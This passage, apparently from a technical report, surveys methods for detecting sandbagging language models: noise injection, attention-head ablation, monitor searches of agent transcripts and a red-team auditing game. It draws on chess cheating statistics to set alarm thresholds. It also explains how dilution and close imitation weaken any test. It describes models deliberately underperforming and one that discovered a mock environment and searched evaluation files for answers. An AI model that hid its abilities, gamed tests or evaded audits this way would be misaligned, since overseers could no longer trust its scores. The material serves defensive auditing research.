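An auditor who has the weights can change the model instead of the questions. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding random noise to the weights and testing the model again. Noise should rarely raise an honest model's score much. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, and the score then rises.

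The noise added to each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Tice and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this with five sets of random numbers, which gives about 500 damaged copies of the model. They then calculated the improvement ratio

φ = m / b

where b is the model's original score and m is the highest score of any damaged copy. These are some of their results:

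| Model | How it came to sandbag | Test | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | Instruction | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | School maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | Incentive | School maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A classifier given only the ratio distinguished sandbagging models from honest ones with an average accuracy of 96.2% on models left out of its training.

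The system prompt asked Mistral Large to do its best, but one of the files it had to open was a developer's note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at maths. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and in its reasoning it gave the note as a reason for answering wrongly. Two copies damaged with noise scored 100%, and neither mentioned the note. These scores are unlikely to be luck. If noise had no effect and each copy had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, the chance of even one perfect score among 500 copies would be about 0.3%.

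The improvement ratio is less useful for detecting mild sandbagging. The highest ratio for any honest model was 1.14. A model that could score 80% but deliberately scored 72% would have a ratio of only about 1.11 if noise restored its full ability, so it would look honest.

Noise can also produce a high ratio without bringing out hidden knowledge. On a test with four options, a model that avoids the right answers might score 10%. Noise that made its choices random would raise the score to about 25%, a ratio of 2.5. The increase would still be suspicious, but only because the original score was below chance.

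### Attempts to repeat the result

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the main effect on a small scale with a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 350 school maths problems. Noise restored the model's performance for only some of the ten sets of random numbers. Sometimes a little noise lowered the score and more of the same noise raised it.

The model in this replication sandbagged crudely, most often by answering without working through the problem, and its accuracy was closely related to how often it did this. Noise may therefore have helped mainly by getting it to show its working again. Small changes to the instruction also strongly affected whether it sandbagged at all.

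Results have been much weaker for models trained to sandbag. After their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection on the game's two sandbagging models. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios overlapped too much to identify sandbagging reliably. One sandbagger reached a ratio of 1.25 on two tasks, but its score sometimes rose with noise even after the password had unlocked it. Models that the team merely told to sandbag typically had a ratio of about 2.

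In November 2026, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used noise injection as a baseline for their own method. Their prompts gave four models an incentive to answer wrongly. These are the scores on MMLU, averaged over five trials with noise:

| Model | Sandbagging | With noise |
|---|---|---|
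| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% |

Noise clearly helped Qwen but not GPT-OSS. Llama's results varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Llama's average on WMDP rose from 14.5% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give.

Adding noise worked even less well on four versions of Mistral trained to hide their abilities. The two password-locked versions scored about 16% with noise. When the researchers instead supplied the first words of the reply, the same models scored 57% and 50%, so they still had the ability. The other two versions were locked with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations, and they scored about zero with noise.

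The results may differ from those of 2024 partly because the researchers chose the noise differently. Tice and colleagues reported the best score from hundreds of damaged copies, measured on the test questions. Niyigaba and colleagues chose their settings on separate questions and reported an average. Looking for the best copy is reasonable for detecting sandbagging, since one large jump in score may be enough to expose it. But the approach doesn't reliably measure a model's real ability, and its two early successes with password-locked models don't seem to generalise.

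Damaging the model more precisely worked better. Niyigaba and colleagues told each of four models to answer honestly and then gave it an incentive to fail, while recording the activity of its attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Under the incentive to fail, heads that normally worked together became less closely linked. In all four models, switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the hidden performance on MMLU than switching off random heads, and it lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 percentage points. An auditor using this method has to assume that a model sandbagging for its own reasons would use the same heads as one following a prompt.

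### Searching real test records

The experiments described so far all gave models an instruction, an incentive or special training to sandbag. The UK AI Security Institute has also looked for sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts of models working as agents, taken from tests it ran between January and March 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 read each transcript three times, each time estimating the probability that the model was deliberately underperforming. The institute flagged any transcript with a median estimate above 50%.

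Claude flagged 12 transcripts, or 0.44%. The researchers read them all and concluded that none contained sandbagging. They did confirm three refusals and two cases in which a model realised it was in a test.

In a test on about 100 artificial transcripts, the monitor detected 84% of deliberate underperformance. If it were equally good at detecting real sandbagging, finding none in 2,700 transcripts would mean that the true rate was probably below about 0.13% (95% confidence).

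Real sandbagging would probably be harder to detect, because the models in the artificial transcripts were told to leave notes explaining their deliberate flaws. In a separate experiment, the institute told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on hacking puzzles without asking for such notes. A monitor that read the model's reasoning reached an AUC of only 0.74, although this figure is imprecise because there were just 17 sandbagging transcripts. The search of past tests is therefore good evidence that models weren't openly planning to fail, but much weaker evidence that none of them failed on purpose.

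One of the flagged transcripts also shows that casual wording can't always disguise a test, because the files in the environment can reveal it. The task was to obtain a computer online. After repeated connection errors, the model began looking through nearby files and found one called "mock_environment.py". It then identified the setting as artificial and searched the evaluation's files for the answer.

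## Setting the threshold and reading an alarm

The UK AI Security Institute could check its monitor's 12 alarms by reading the transcripts. A statistical alarm rarely comes with evidence that is so easy to check. The auditor has to decide beforehand how unusual a result must be to raise an alarm, and afterwards how strong the evidence is. Chess officials have dealt with both questions for over a decade, because players who secretly consult a chess program, or engine, leave a statistical trace in their moves.

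### How Regan's chess model works

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong player himself, developed the method that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) relies on. An engine first values every legal move in a position, using the value of a pawn as the unit. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, then gives the probability that a player chooses move i as

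pᵢ = p₁^(rᵢ), where rᵢ = exp((δᵢ / s)^c)

Here p₁ is the probability of the best move, and δᵢ is how much worse move i is. A lower sensitivity s reflects a player who is better at noticing small differences between moves, and a higher consistency c reflects one who is better at avoiding big mistakes. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, which determines p₁.

Regan takes s and c from the player's rating, a number that goes up with wins and down with losses. A novice is typically rated about 1000, a master 2200 and a world champion 2800. The table shows the probabilities in a position with three legal moves. For the stronger player, it uses the values Regan fitted to a grandmaster tournament in Montreal in 1979 (s = 0.041, c = 0.385). The weaker player's values are invented (s = 0.10, c = 0.35).

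| Move | Value lost, in pawns | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 72% | 64% |
| Second best | 0.10 | 27% | 29% |
| Worst | 0.50 | 1% | 7% |

Adding up p₁ over all the moves in a tournament gives the number of times the player should agree with the engine. The z-score is

z = (actual agreements − expected agreements) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the number of agreements. Players with a rating of 2500 choose the engine's favourite move about 53% of the time, according to Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*. Over 200 moves, that comes to about 107 agreements, with a standard deviation of about 7. A player who agreed with the engine 135 times would have a z of about 4. Regan then lowers z by 10% to 15%, because neighbouring moves in a game aren't independent. He runs similar tests on the size of a player's errors and on agreement with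 any of several equally good moves.

A simple limit on agreement with the engine, such as 70%, wouldn't work, because some positions have more reasonable moves than others. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place in Montreal, but Tal had the highest agreement in the tournament, at 61.6%, and Karpov had the lowest, at 49.9%. The model's predicted agreement for the positions they faced was also higher for Tal, at 56.8%, than for Karpov, at 51.0%.

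Regan can also run the calculation backwards, by finding the values of s and c that best fit the moves and converting them into a rating, which he calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating. For Montreal he got 2625 for Karpov, give or take 155, and 2730 for Tal, give or take 185. Karpov's official rating was 90 points higher than Tal's, but the margins of error in Regan's estimates are too wide to say who played better. Regan warns against using this rating to test for cheating, because comparing it with a player's official rating exaggerates the z-score.

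### How high a z-score has to be

FIDE's system has two stages. The first is a quick screening that counts agreements and errors without allowing for the difficulty of the positions. On its scale, described in Regan's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), 50 is the expected result for the player's rating and 5 points are one standard deviation. Scores of 65, 70 and 75 bring increasingly serious alerts, but these are not formal judgements. The second stage is the full test, which uses the model above. In the mid-2010s it took four to eight hours of computing per game, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for the screening.

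In 2013 Regan proposed a threshold of z = 3 for two uses of a result: helping arbiters decide whom to watch during a tournament, and supporting other evidence, such as a sighting of a hidden phone. He thought a result needed a z above 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5, to serve as evidence on its own.

These numbers are easier to judge as probabilities. Regan estimates that players make about 100,000 tournament appearances a year in events notable enough for someone to keep the games. The last column shows how many of those appearances would reach each z-score if everyone were honest.

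| z-score | Chance for an honest player | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3.2 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 294,000 | 0.34 |
| 4.75 | 1 in 983,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 |

An honest player would trigger an alarm about once every three years with a threshold of 4.5, and about once every 35 years with a threshold of 5.

The chance that an honest player gets a high score is still not the chance that a high scorer is honest. To get from one to the other, an official needs the base rate, which is the share of players who cheat, and Bayes' rule:

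odds of cheating after the alarm = odds before × (power / false positive rate)

Regan puts the rate of in-person cheating at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000. Even if every cheater scored above 4, a z of 4 would raise the odds of cheating from 1 to 10,000 to only about 3 to 1. A z of 5 would raise them to about 350 to 1, or 99.7%. Sports tribunals often require "comfortable satisfaction", which Regan interprets as 99% to 99.9%. Online, where he thinks at least 1 player in 100 cheats, a z of 4 gives odds of about 300 to 1.

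Regan argues that the test's power does not affect these odds, because a less sensitive test would also give honest players fewer high scores. This seems wrong if the z-scores are properly calibrated, since calibration fixes how often honest players score above 4. If the test detected only a tenth of cheaters, the odds would be a tenth as high.

### When the baseline is out of date

The model compares a player with their rating, so an honest player who has improved faster than their rating will look suspicious. The pandemic made this problem much worse. Official ratings hardly moved for more than a year because there were few in-person tournaments, but young players kept getting better.

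*Pandemic Lag* (Regan, 2021) corrected for this with a rough formula. It added 15 rating points for each month since April 2020 for most teenagers and 25 for younger children, but less for players who already had high ratings or long playing records. The American junior Annie Wang's rating had been stuck at 2384. Fifteen months at 15 points is 225, which the two reductions (factors of 0.616 and 0.707) cut to 98, so Regan treated her as a 2482 player.

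He checked the formula against the quality of the moves at that summer's US junior women's championship. The ten players' ratings averaged 2101 officially and 2300 after correction. The estimate from their moves was 2337, with a margin of about 80 points, so the official ratings were clearly too low. In an extreme case, Regan (2023) later estimated in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* that the Indian player Velpula Sarayu, officially rated 1845, was playing at about 2398.

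A gap that large would add about 8 percentage points to agreement with the engine, by a slight extrapolation from Regan's 2013 figures. Over 200 moves, this would raise an honest player's z by more than 2. Collecting more games would make the problem worse, because the error from a wrong baseline grows in proportion to the number of moves, while random variation grows only with its square root. Over 800 moves, the same player would average a z of more than 4.

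An auditor with an outdated reference sample has the same problem. If a provider announced a software upgrade in March and the reference sample dates from January, a larger test will only make the auditor more confident in a false alarm. Regan dealt with this by looking at the whole field. If most of the players in a youth event seem to be beating their ratings, outdated ratings are a more likely explanation than cheating. An auditor can likewise check whether the same model has shifted at several unrelated providers.

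### The Niemann dispute

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, the world chess champion, lost to 19-year-old Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and implied that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person.

A month later Chess.com, which had removed Niemann from one of its own tournaments, published a 72-page report. The site concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in over 100 online games, some of them for prize money (Doggers, *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games*). It called his rise in over-the-board chess "statistically extraordinary", but also acknowledged "a lack of concrete statistical evidence" that he had cheated in person (quoted in PC Gamer, *Chess scandal re-ignites*).

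Regan examined the Sinquefield Cup and 13 other tournaments that Niemann had played in person over three years, and found no statistical evidence of cheating. The Chess.com reporter TarjeiJS wrote in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan's own analysis of the online games found cheating in 32 to 55 of them. Regan and Chess.com disagreed about how many online games Niemann had cheated in, but both found more than he had admitted, and neither found proof that he had cheated in person. Regan told Time that he wasn't exonerating Niemann, only reporting that Niemann's play was within the expected range.

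That caution is justified, because a test with such a high threshold misses a lot of cheating. Regan roughly estimates that his method has a fair chance of detecting a player who cheats on three moves per game over six to nine games. In the 200-move example, using the engine for one move in each of nine games would add only about four agreements, or half a standard deviation. Yet one move can decide a game between grandmasters. ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros* reports that the commission accepted this argument from Carlsen. Fabiano Caruana, another top grandmaster, has said he knows of a cheater whom Regan's test missed.

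The threshold matters even for heavier cheating. If a cheater's z-score averages 4, a threshold of 5 would catch them in about 16% of tournaments and a threshold of 3 in about 84%.

In FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, the commission found no over-the-board cheating by Niemann, but cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation because Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report had given him reasonable grounds for suspicion. It fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason and said he should have complained to the organisers in confidence.

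In terms of Bayes' rule, the online cheating raised the odds before the test, and the test added no evidence against Niemann. Under Bayes' rule, people who agree on how strong the evidence is should all move in the same direction. This contradicts David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist, who thought the Chess.com report should move everyone towards a 50% chance that Niemann had cheated in person, whether they had started at 15% or 80%.

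### Players who lose on purpose

Regan's test checks for play that is too good for a player's record. Sandbagging in chess is the reverse, where a player loses on purpose to lower their rating, then enters a tournament for weaker players and wins the prize. FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) count this as cheating.

Statistics have played only a small part in catching sandbagging in chess. Contributors to a US Chess forum thread, *Is sandbagging against the rules?*, say it is hard to tell a player who is losing deliberately from one who is having a bad day. They say rating floors are probably the federation's main defence. For example, a player whose rating has peaked in the 1800s can't normally fall below 1600, however many games they lose. Some organisers also keep their own lists of minimum ratings for particular players.

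A safety evaluator could similarly treat a model as at least as capable as its best genuine score under any conditions indicates. This would make a later drop in scores less useful to the model, though it wouldn't detect sandbagging. Like a rating floor, the rule helps only if the model has shown its ability at least once.

Regan mentions a single request to examine suspected sandbaggers. They lost nearly all their games, but their moves were at a level above 3000, higher than any human's rating. A model could similarly work through a problem correctly and then give the wrong final answer, so an auditor should read the working as well as the score.

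Low scores are also more likely than high ones to have an innocent cause. A z of 4 above expectations is hard to reach by accident, but a model can fall that far below them because the software cut its answers short, misread their format or counted refusals as mistakes. An auditor should rule out these causes before giving a low score the weight that chess officials give a high one.

### False alarms from repeated tests

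Niemann plays about 25 events a year, and Regan compares testing all of them to giving the same athlete 25 drug tests. Auditors of language models may test far more often. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false positive rate would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint. Monitoring 189 endpoints, as Chauvin and colleagues did, would produce over 16,000 a year.

Real changes are much rarer than false alarms. At the rate found at Fireworks, about two changes per endpoint per year, there would be 88 false alarms for each real change, counting only the first alarm from that change. To limit false alarms to one a year across all 189 endpoints, each test would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 1.7 million. For a normally distributed score, that means a z of about 4.85, close to the chess threshold.

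A less demanding remedy is to wait for the alarm to repeat. If hourly tests are independent, two false alarms in a row should happen about 0.9 times a year per endpoint, and three in a row about once a century. A lasting change will keep triggering the alarm, so waiting delays detection by only a few hours. However, the rule will miss a substitution that lasts only for the busiest hour of the day. It also fails if the auditor compares every new sample with the same small reference sample, because if that reference is unusual, false alarms will come in long runs. The anytime-valid tests described earlier also allow for repeated checking.

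Searching for the most suspicious results after the data are in is also a form of repeated testing. Suppose a player seems to have cheated only in games 5 to 8 of a nine-game tournament. There are 45 possible runs of consecutive games, so an official who looked for the most suspicious run would have to multiply its p-value by up to 45. A z of 4 would then count as about 1 in 700 instead of 1 in 31,574. If the official allowed any combination of games, there would be 511 possibilities, and the same z would count as about 1 in 62. An auditor who searches a benchmark for the subject in which a model did worst needs to correct for the number of subjects in the same way.

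Several moderate alarms can together be strong evidence that something is wrong somewhere. Regan imagines a tournament of 500 players in which three have a z of 3.54. He combines their scores into a z of 6.13 and concludes that some cheating almost certainly occurred, though the evidence isn't enough to convict any of the three. The evidence is much weaker than a z of 6.13 suggests, because his calculation treats the three players as if they had been picked in advance, when they are the three highest scorers out of 500. If all 500 players were honest, the chance that at least three would score that high is about 1 in 6,500. That is still good evidence, and an auditor who got the same result from 500 endpoints should investigate.

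### When most models are honest

Base rates cause even more trouble in tests for sandbagging, where false positive rates are much higher than in chess. Lin and colleagues found that the consistency test C³ detected 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate. Nobody knows what share of models sandbag, but suppose 1% do. Of 10,000 models, 100 would be sandbagging, and the test would flag 67 of them. It would also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 67 of the 562 alarms, or 12%, would be correct.

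| Share of models that sandbag | Share of alarms that are right | Sandbaggers among models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 60% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 93% | 26% |

If 1% of models sandbag, an alarm raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1% to about 12%. Passing the test is weak evidence of honesty. If half of all models sandbagged, about a quarter of those that passed would be sandbagging.

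The auditor can sometimes improve on a general base rate. A model with a clear incentive to do badly on a particular test, or one that has sandbagged on another, should get a higher starting probability. Niemann's confession raised the starting probability in his case in the same way. The auditor should choose the starting probability before seeing the result, or they may count the alarm twice.

Following the chess example would mean making the threshold much stricter, but this is difficult for sandbagging. To go from 1% to 99% sure that a model is sandbagging after one alarm, with power still at 67%, the auditor would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 15,000. Showing that a test is that reliable would require running it on around 44,000 honest models without a false alarm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 171 genuine models to set their cutoff. Even if none had raised an alarm, the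 true false positive rate could still have been as high as 1.7%.

Regan has enough recorded games from real players to assemble millions of simulated performances and check his z-scores with them. An auditor looking for changes at an endpoint can do something similar by sampling a copy of the genuine model thousands of times. But thousands of answers from one honest model can't show how often other honest models would fail a sandbagging test.

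### What a second test adds

A second test can provide much of the benefit of a stricter threshold if it is independent of the first. Each alarm from a test with 67% power and a 5% false positive rate multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 13.4. If the initial probability is 1%, one alarm raises it to 12%, a second to 64% and a third to 96%. However, requiring every test to raise an alarm catches fewer sandbagging models. Two tests would catch 45% of them, and three would catch 30%.

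Regan combines z-scores in a similar way. For two independent scores of equal weight,

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

One score might come from the quality of a player's moves and the other from behaviour that a website records, such as time taken and switches to another window. If the scores are independent, two scores of 3.5 combine to 4.95, which an honest player would reach about once in 2.7 million times. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the divisor rises from √2 to √3 and the combined score falls to 4.04, which an honest player would reach about once in 38,000 times.

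Two tests on the same text are likely to be correlated, because anything odd about that text can affect both. For example, an honest model that gives rambling answers might fail both a test of wording and a test of consistency. Suppose an honest model that fails the first test has a 60% chance of failing the second, and a sandbagging model that fails the first has an 80% chance. The probability of sandbagging would then be only 15% after two alarms, compared with 12% after one.

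Repeating the test on new text removes some of this correlation but not all of it. It helps if the first alarm came from an unlucky sample. But a model that is honest and naturally inconsistent will probably fail again, and the auditor will have learned only that the inconsistency is real. A better second test would depend on something other than consistency. For example, after an alarm from C³, an auditor with access to the weights could try elicitation through further training.

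Unusual circumstances can also strengthen an alarm if they are relevant. Regan compares a player who wears a heavy sweater in June with one who wears green trainers. Few players do either, but only the sweater could help someone cheat, by hiding a device. In a real case he describes, a player in a heavy sweater had a z of 3.29. A better version of his model later gave readings above 5, and further games took the total above 6. For an auditor, a hidden system prompt telling the model to do badly would be like the sweater, while a fondness for double negatives, which one of the benign models in the 2025 auditing game had, would be more like the trainers.

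### What to do after an alarm

The auditor should first save everything, including the prompts, full replies, settings and times, because the endpoint may have changed by the next day. FIDE's ethics commission faced a similar problem in 2026, when a complaint relied mostly on links to social media posts. It refused to consider evidence that existed only as a link, since someone could later edit or delete the page.

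The auditor should next repeat the test on fresh prompts, with the method, sample size and threshold fixed in advance. The new result should be judged separately from the first, which drew attention only because it was extreme. If the auditor wants to know whether the model has changed, a new reference sample also helps, provided it comes from a trusted source.

If the difference persists, the auditor should look for an ordinary explanation in how the provider serves the model, such as a different temperature or system prompt. To find one, the auditor can read the provider's changelog, test the same model elsewhere and try the most plausible settings on a copy of the model. If the auditor suspects sandbagging, they should also rescore the answers by hand and check that the model received the whole question.

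It is worth asking for an explanation only at that point, ideally in private. Time describes Regan telling a grandmaster over a video call that his games looked like cheating and asking what had happened. The player denied cheating, and Regan passed his findings to the website that had hired him. A provider may be more helpful, because its logs would show a routing error or new weights. If the provider says nothing has changed, the auditor can ask for the kinds of proof described earlier, such as a shared seed or a signed hash of the weights.

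Chess officials also look for non-statistical evidence. As of 2022, FIDE had never punished a player on statistics alone. For online games, FIDE (2024) allows a finding of cheating when the statistics fall short but there is other evidence, such as video or a grandmaster's opinion. In a sandbagging case, the equivalent might be a training record, reasoning in which the model plans to fail, or a jump in its score after further training.

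### Weighing a false accusation against a miss

How sure the auditor needs to be depends on what will happen next. If acting against an honest party costs F and failing to act against a guilty one costs M, it is worth acting when the probability of guilt is above

F / (F + M)

If missing a sandbagging model is 50 times as bad as running another round of tests, the auditor should run the tests whenever the probability of sandbagging is above about 2%. An alarm that implies a 12% probability is therefore more than enough. But if making a false public accusation is 99 times as bad as failing to make a true one, the auditor should be at least 99% sure before making one.

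Publishing suspicions based on an untested method can go wrong, as the case of former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik shows. From 2023 he posted statistics about named players' results in online tournaments that he called "Cheating Tuesdays". He questioned one leading player's winning streaks, but experts consulted by FIDE found that they were normal for someone of that strength. Kramnik replied that the experts had misdescribed his method and that he was asking for investigations, not accusing anyone.

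In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission banned him for two years, with the second year suspended. In *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the commission accepted that the experts hadn't proved his method unreliable, because he had never fully disclosed it. But the majority held that a method nobody had validated couldn't justify publicly linking named players with cheating, even if it justified a private inquiry. At least one player had suffered panic attacks and withdrawn from competition. The chairman dissented on this charge, arguing that publishing statistics isn't in itself an accusation.

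Naming a provider is easier to justify than naming a player. The provider's customers are paying for a particular model and have an interest in knowing what they get. Anyone can repeat the test if the auditor publishes the prompts and code. The auditor can also report exactly what the test found, for example that on two dates an endpoint's answers differed from those of the published weights, along with the false positive rate and the number of endpoints tested.

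A miss may be far more serious with sandbagging than in chess, because a developer could release a model with dangerous abilities and too few safeguards. False alarms can also do harm. They can delay a useful model, and if most alarms turn out to be false, people may stop investigating them. Developers can limit both problems by responding to a suspicious result with stronger safeguards and more elicitation, which they can do before deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

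## How well the signal survives evasion

A high threshold protects honest providers and developers from false alarms, but it also makes evasion easier for dishonest ones, who only have to keep the outputs close enough to what the auditor expects. The closer the outputs are, the less any test can detect, and a simple formula gives the limit.

### A limit on every test

The formula uses the total variation distance between two distributions of outputs. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each possible output. It is also the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. An alarm is an event, and its probability is the false positive rate if nothing has changed and the power if something has. Therefore

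power ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance

In the coin example, where the genuine model outputs "heads" 70% of the time and the substitute 50%, the distance is 0.2, so a test that uses one answer and has a 5% false positive rate can detect the substitute at most 25% of the time.

Researchers have argued over this bound in work on detecting AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used it to show that even the best possible detector has an AUC below 0.7 if the distance between human and AI writing is below 0.2. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine many texts from the same source. Unless the two sources write identically, the distance between their collections of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow.

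Pinsker's inequality limits how fast the distance can grow:

total variation distance ≤ √(D / 2)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an output, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergences of independent responses add up. If each of a provider's responses diverges from the genuine model's by 0.0001 nats, then over 200 responses D is 0.02 and the distance is at most 0.1. A test with a 5% false positive rate can then have a power of at most 15%.

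Even that is optimistic. The last column below gives the approximate power of the best possible test, which requires exact knowledge of both distributions.

| Responses | Ceiling from Pinsker's inequality | Power of the best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 16% |
| 20,000 | No limit | 64% |
| 31,000 | No limit | 80% |

Enough responses will reveal any fixed difference, but a well-chosen prompt needs far fewer because it increases the divergence per response. B3IT's border inputs, on which two tokens tie as the most likely, are an extreme case. If a change breaks the tie completely, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per response, almost 7,000 times that in the example above.

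Chauvin and colleagues prove that with n answers from before such a change and n from after it, any test's false positive and miss rates add up to at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is about 6% for three answers on each side and 0.05% for ten. They also found that sending five border inputs ten times each worked better than sending one 50 times. But an auditor has to search for border inputs again for each model, because a prompt that produces a tie in one model is hardly more likely than any other to produce a tie in a different model.

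### The price of dilution

A provider can weaken the signal by using the substitute for only some requests. If the substitute answers a share ε of them, the total variation distance for a single response is ε times what it would be in a complete swap. With one answer in ten from the substitute, the share of "heads" in the coin example falls from 70% to 68%, rather than to 50% as in a complete swap. Detecting this takes about 8,400 answers per side, compared with 93 for a complete swap. When a test compares averages, the number of answers it needs grows roughly with 1/ε².

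Cai and colleagues observed this loss of power in Model Equality Testing. When an 8-bit version answered 20% of the requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false positive rate, so it was no more likely to flag this provider than an honest one.

Counting unusual responses, as *API-TAIL* does, can avoid much of the cost, because an answer that the genuine model would almost never give is strong evidence by itself. Suppose half of the substitute's answers in the coin example end in an exclamation mark, which the genuine model almost never uses. The auditor raises an alarm on seeing even one. The chance of that in m answers is at least

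1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ

where q is the share of the substitute's answers that stand out, here 50%. The table shows how many answers each method needs for 80% power.

| Share of requests answered by the substitute | Comparing the rate of "heads" (answers per side) | Looking for an exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93 | 3 |
| 40% | about 550 | 8 |
| 20% | about 2,100 | 16 |
| 10% | about 8,400 | 32 |
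| 5% | about 33,000 | 64 |

Halving the substitute's share doubles the number of answers in the last column and roughly quadruples the number in the middle column. But the test in the last column works only if the genuine model uses exclamation marks very rarely. With 32 answers, the false positive rate stays below 5% only if at most about one in 640 genuine answers contains an exclamation mark. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 1,900 answers from the genuine model with no exclamation marks. Much of the sampling therefore goes into the reference sample, which the auditor can reuse.

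Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove a general version of this result in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). Their method, IRIS, requests random numbers or strings and counts the replies that look least like the genuine model's. They tested it on 17 models available through OpenRouter. For the median pair of sufficiently different models, it needed about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests when the substitute answered 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of them. These numbers match the table by coincidence, since their criterion was an AUC of 0.95, but the number of requests grows at the same rate in both cases.

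The advantage shrinks in practice. The version of IRIS meant for real audits is better protected against false positives, but the number of requests it needs again grows with 1/ε². With 80 requests, it had an average power of 85% against a substitute that answered 30% of them, and a false positive rate of 1.7%. This average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, either because the two models were close relatives or because the genuine model's answers weren't distinctive enough.

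IRIS also found differences between the two providers in 14 of 15 pairs serving the same open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these to quantisation and low-level software, which an auditor might consider legitimate.

### The sandbagging auditing game

None of the substitutes in these calculations was designed to resemble the genuine model. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025, a red team of three or four people set out to defeat the auditors. They prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a blue team of about the same size had to tell them apart.

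The red team could give the benign models odd habits, but a benign model wasn't allowed to score more than five percentage points below the model it was made from on the tasks in the game. Taylor and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably verify that a model has lost an ability rather than learned to hide it, so a larger drop might have been sandbagging. A referee also read the transcripts and ruled out benign models that showed signs of bad intent.

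In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In phase two, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably led the blue team to exaggerate its estimates.

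| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly when it couldn't train the models, and only two when it could. The red team had trained one model, Cedar, to imitate a real weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, and in phase one it wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

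Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B as its trusted reference, yet thought Yew was almost certainly sandbagging, partly because the team expected a larger model to do better. A behavioural fingerprint might have shown that the two models matched, but the rules forbade the blue team from tracing the models it tested to their originals. An auditor of a real model could make this comparison, though it would only help if the model were a copy of one the auditor had.

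Most of the blue team's errors in phase one came from trying new prompts and looking for a jump in the score. The team expected sandbaggers to improve more than honest models, but some honest models gained more than Cedar, even from prompts that shouldn't have helped, such as Bible verses. Different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted reference was a poor guide to how much an honest model should improve.

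The blue team had done better in a trial game, where the red team made little effort to deceive it. In that game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged none of the three benign models. The final game is good evidence that methods that work on crude sandbagging can fail against a careful opponent. It isn't evidence that the methods were worse than guessing, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would get at most one right 19% of the time.

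### Why a cure can be a poor test

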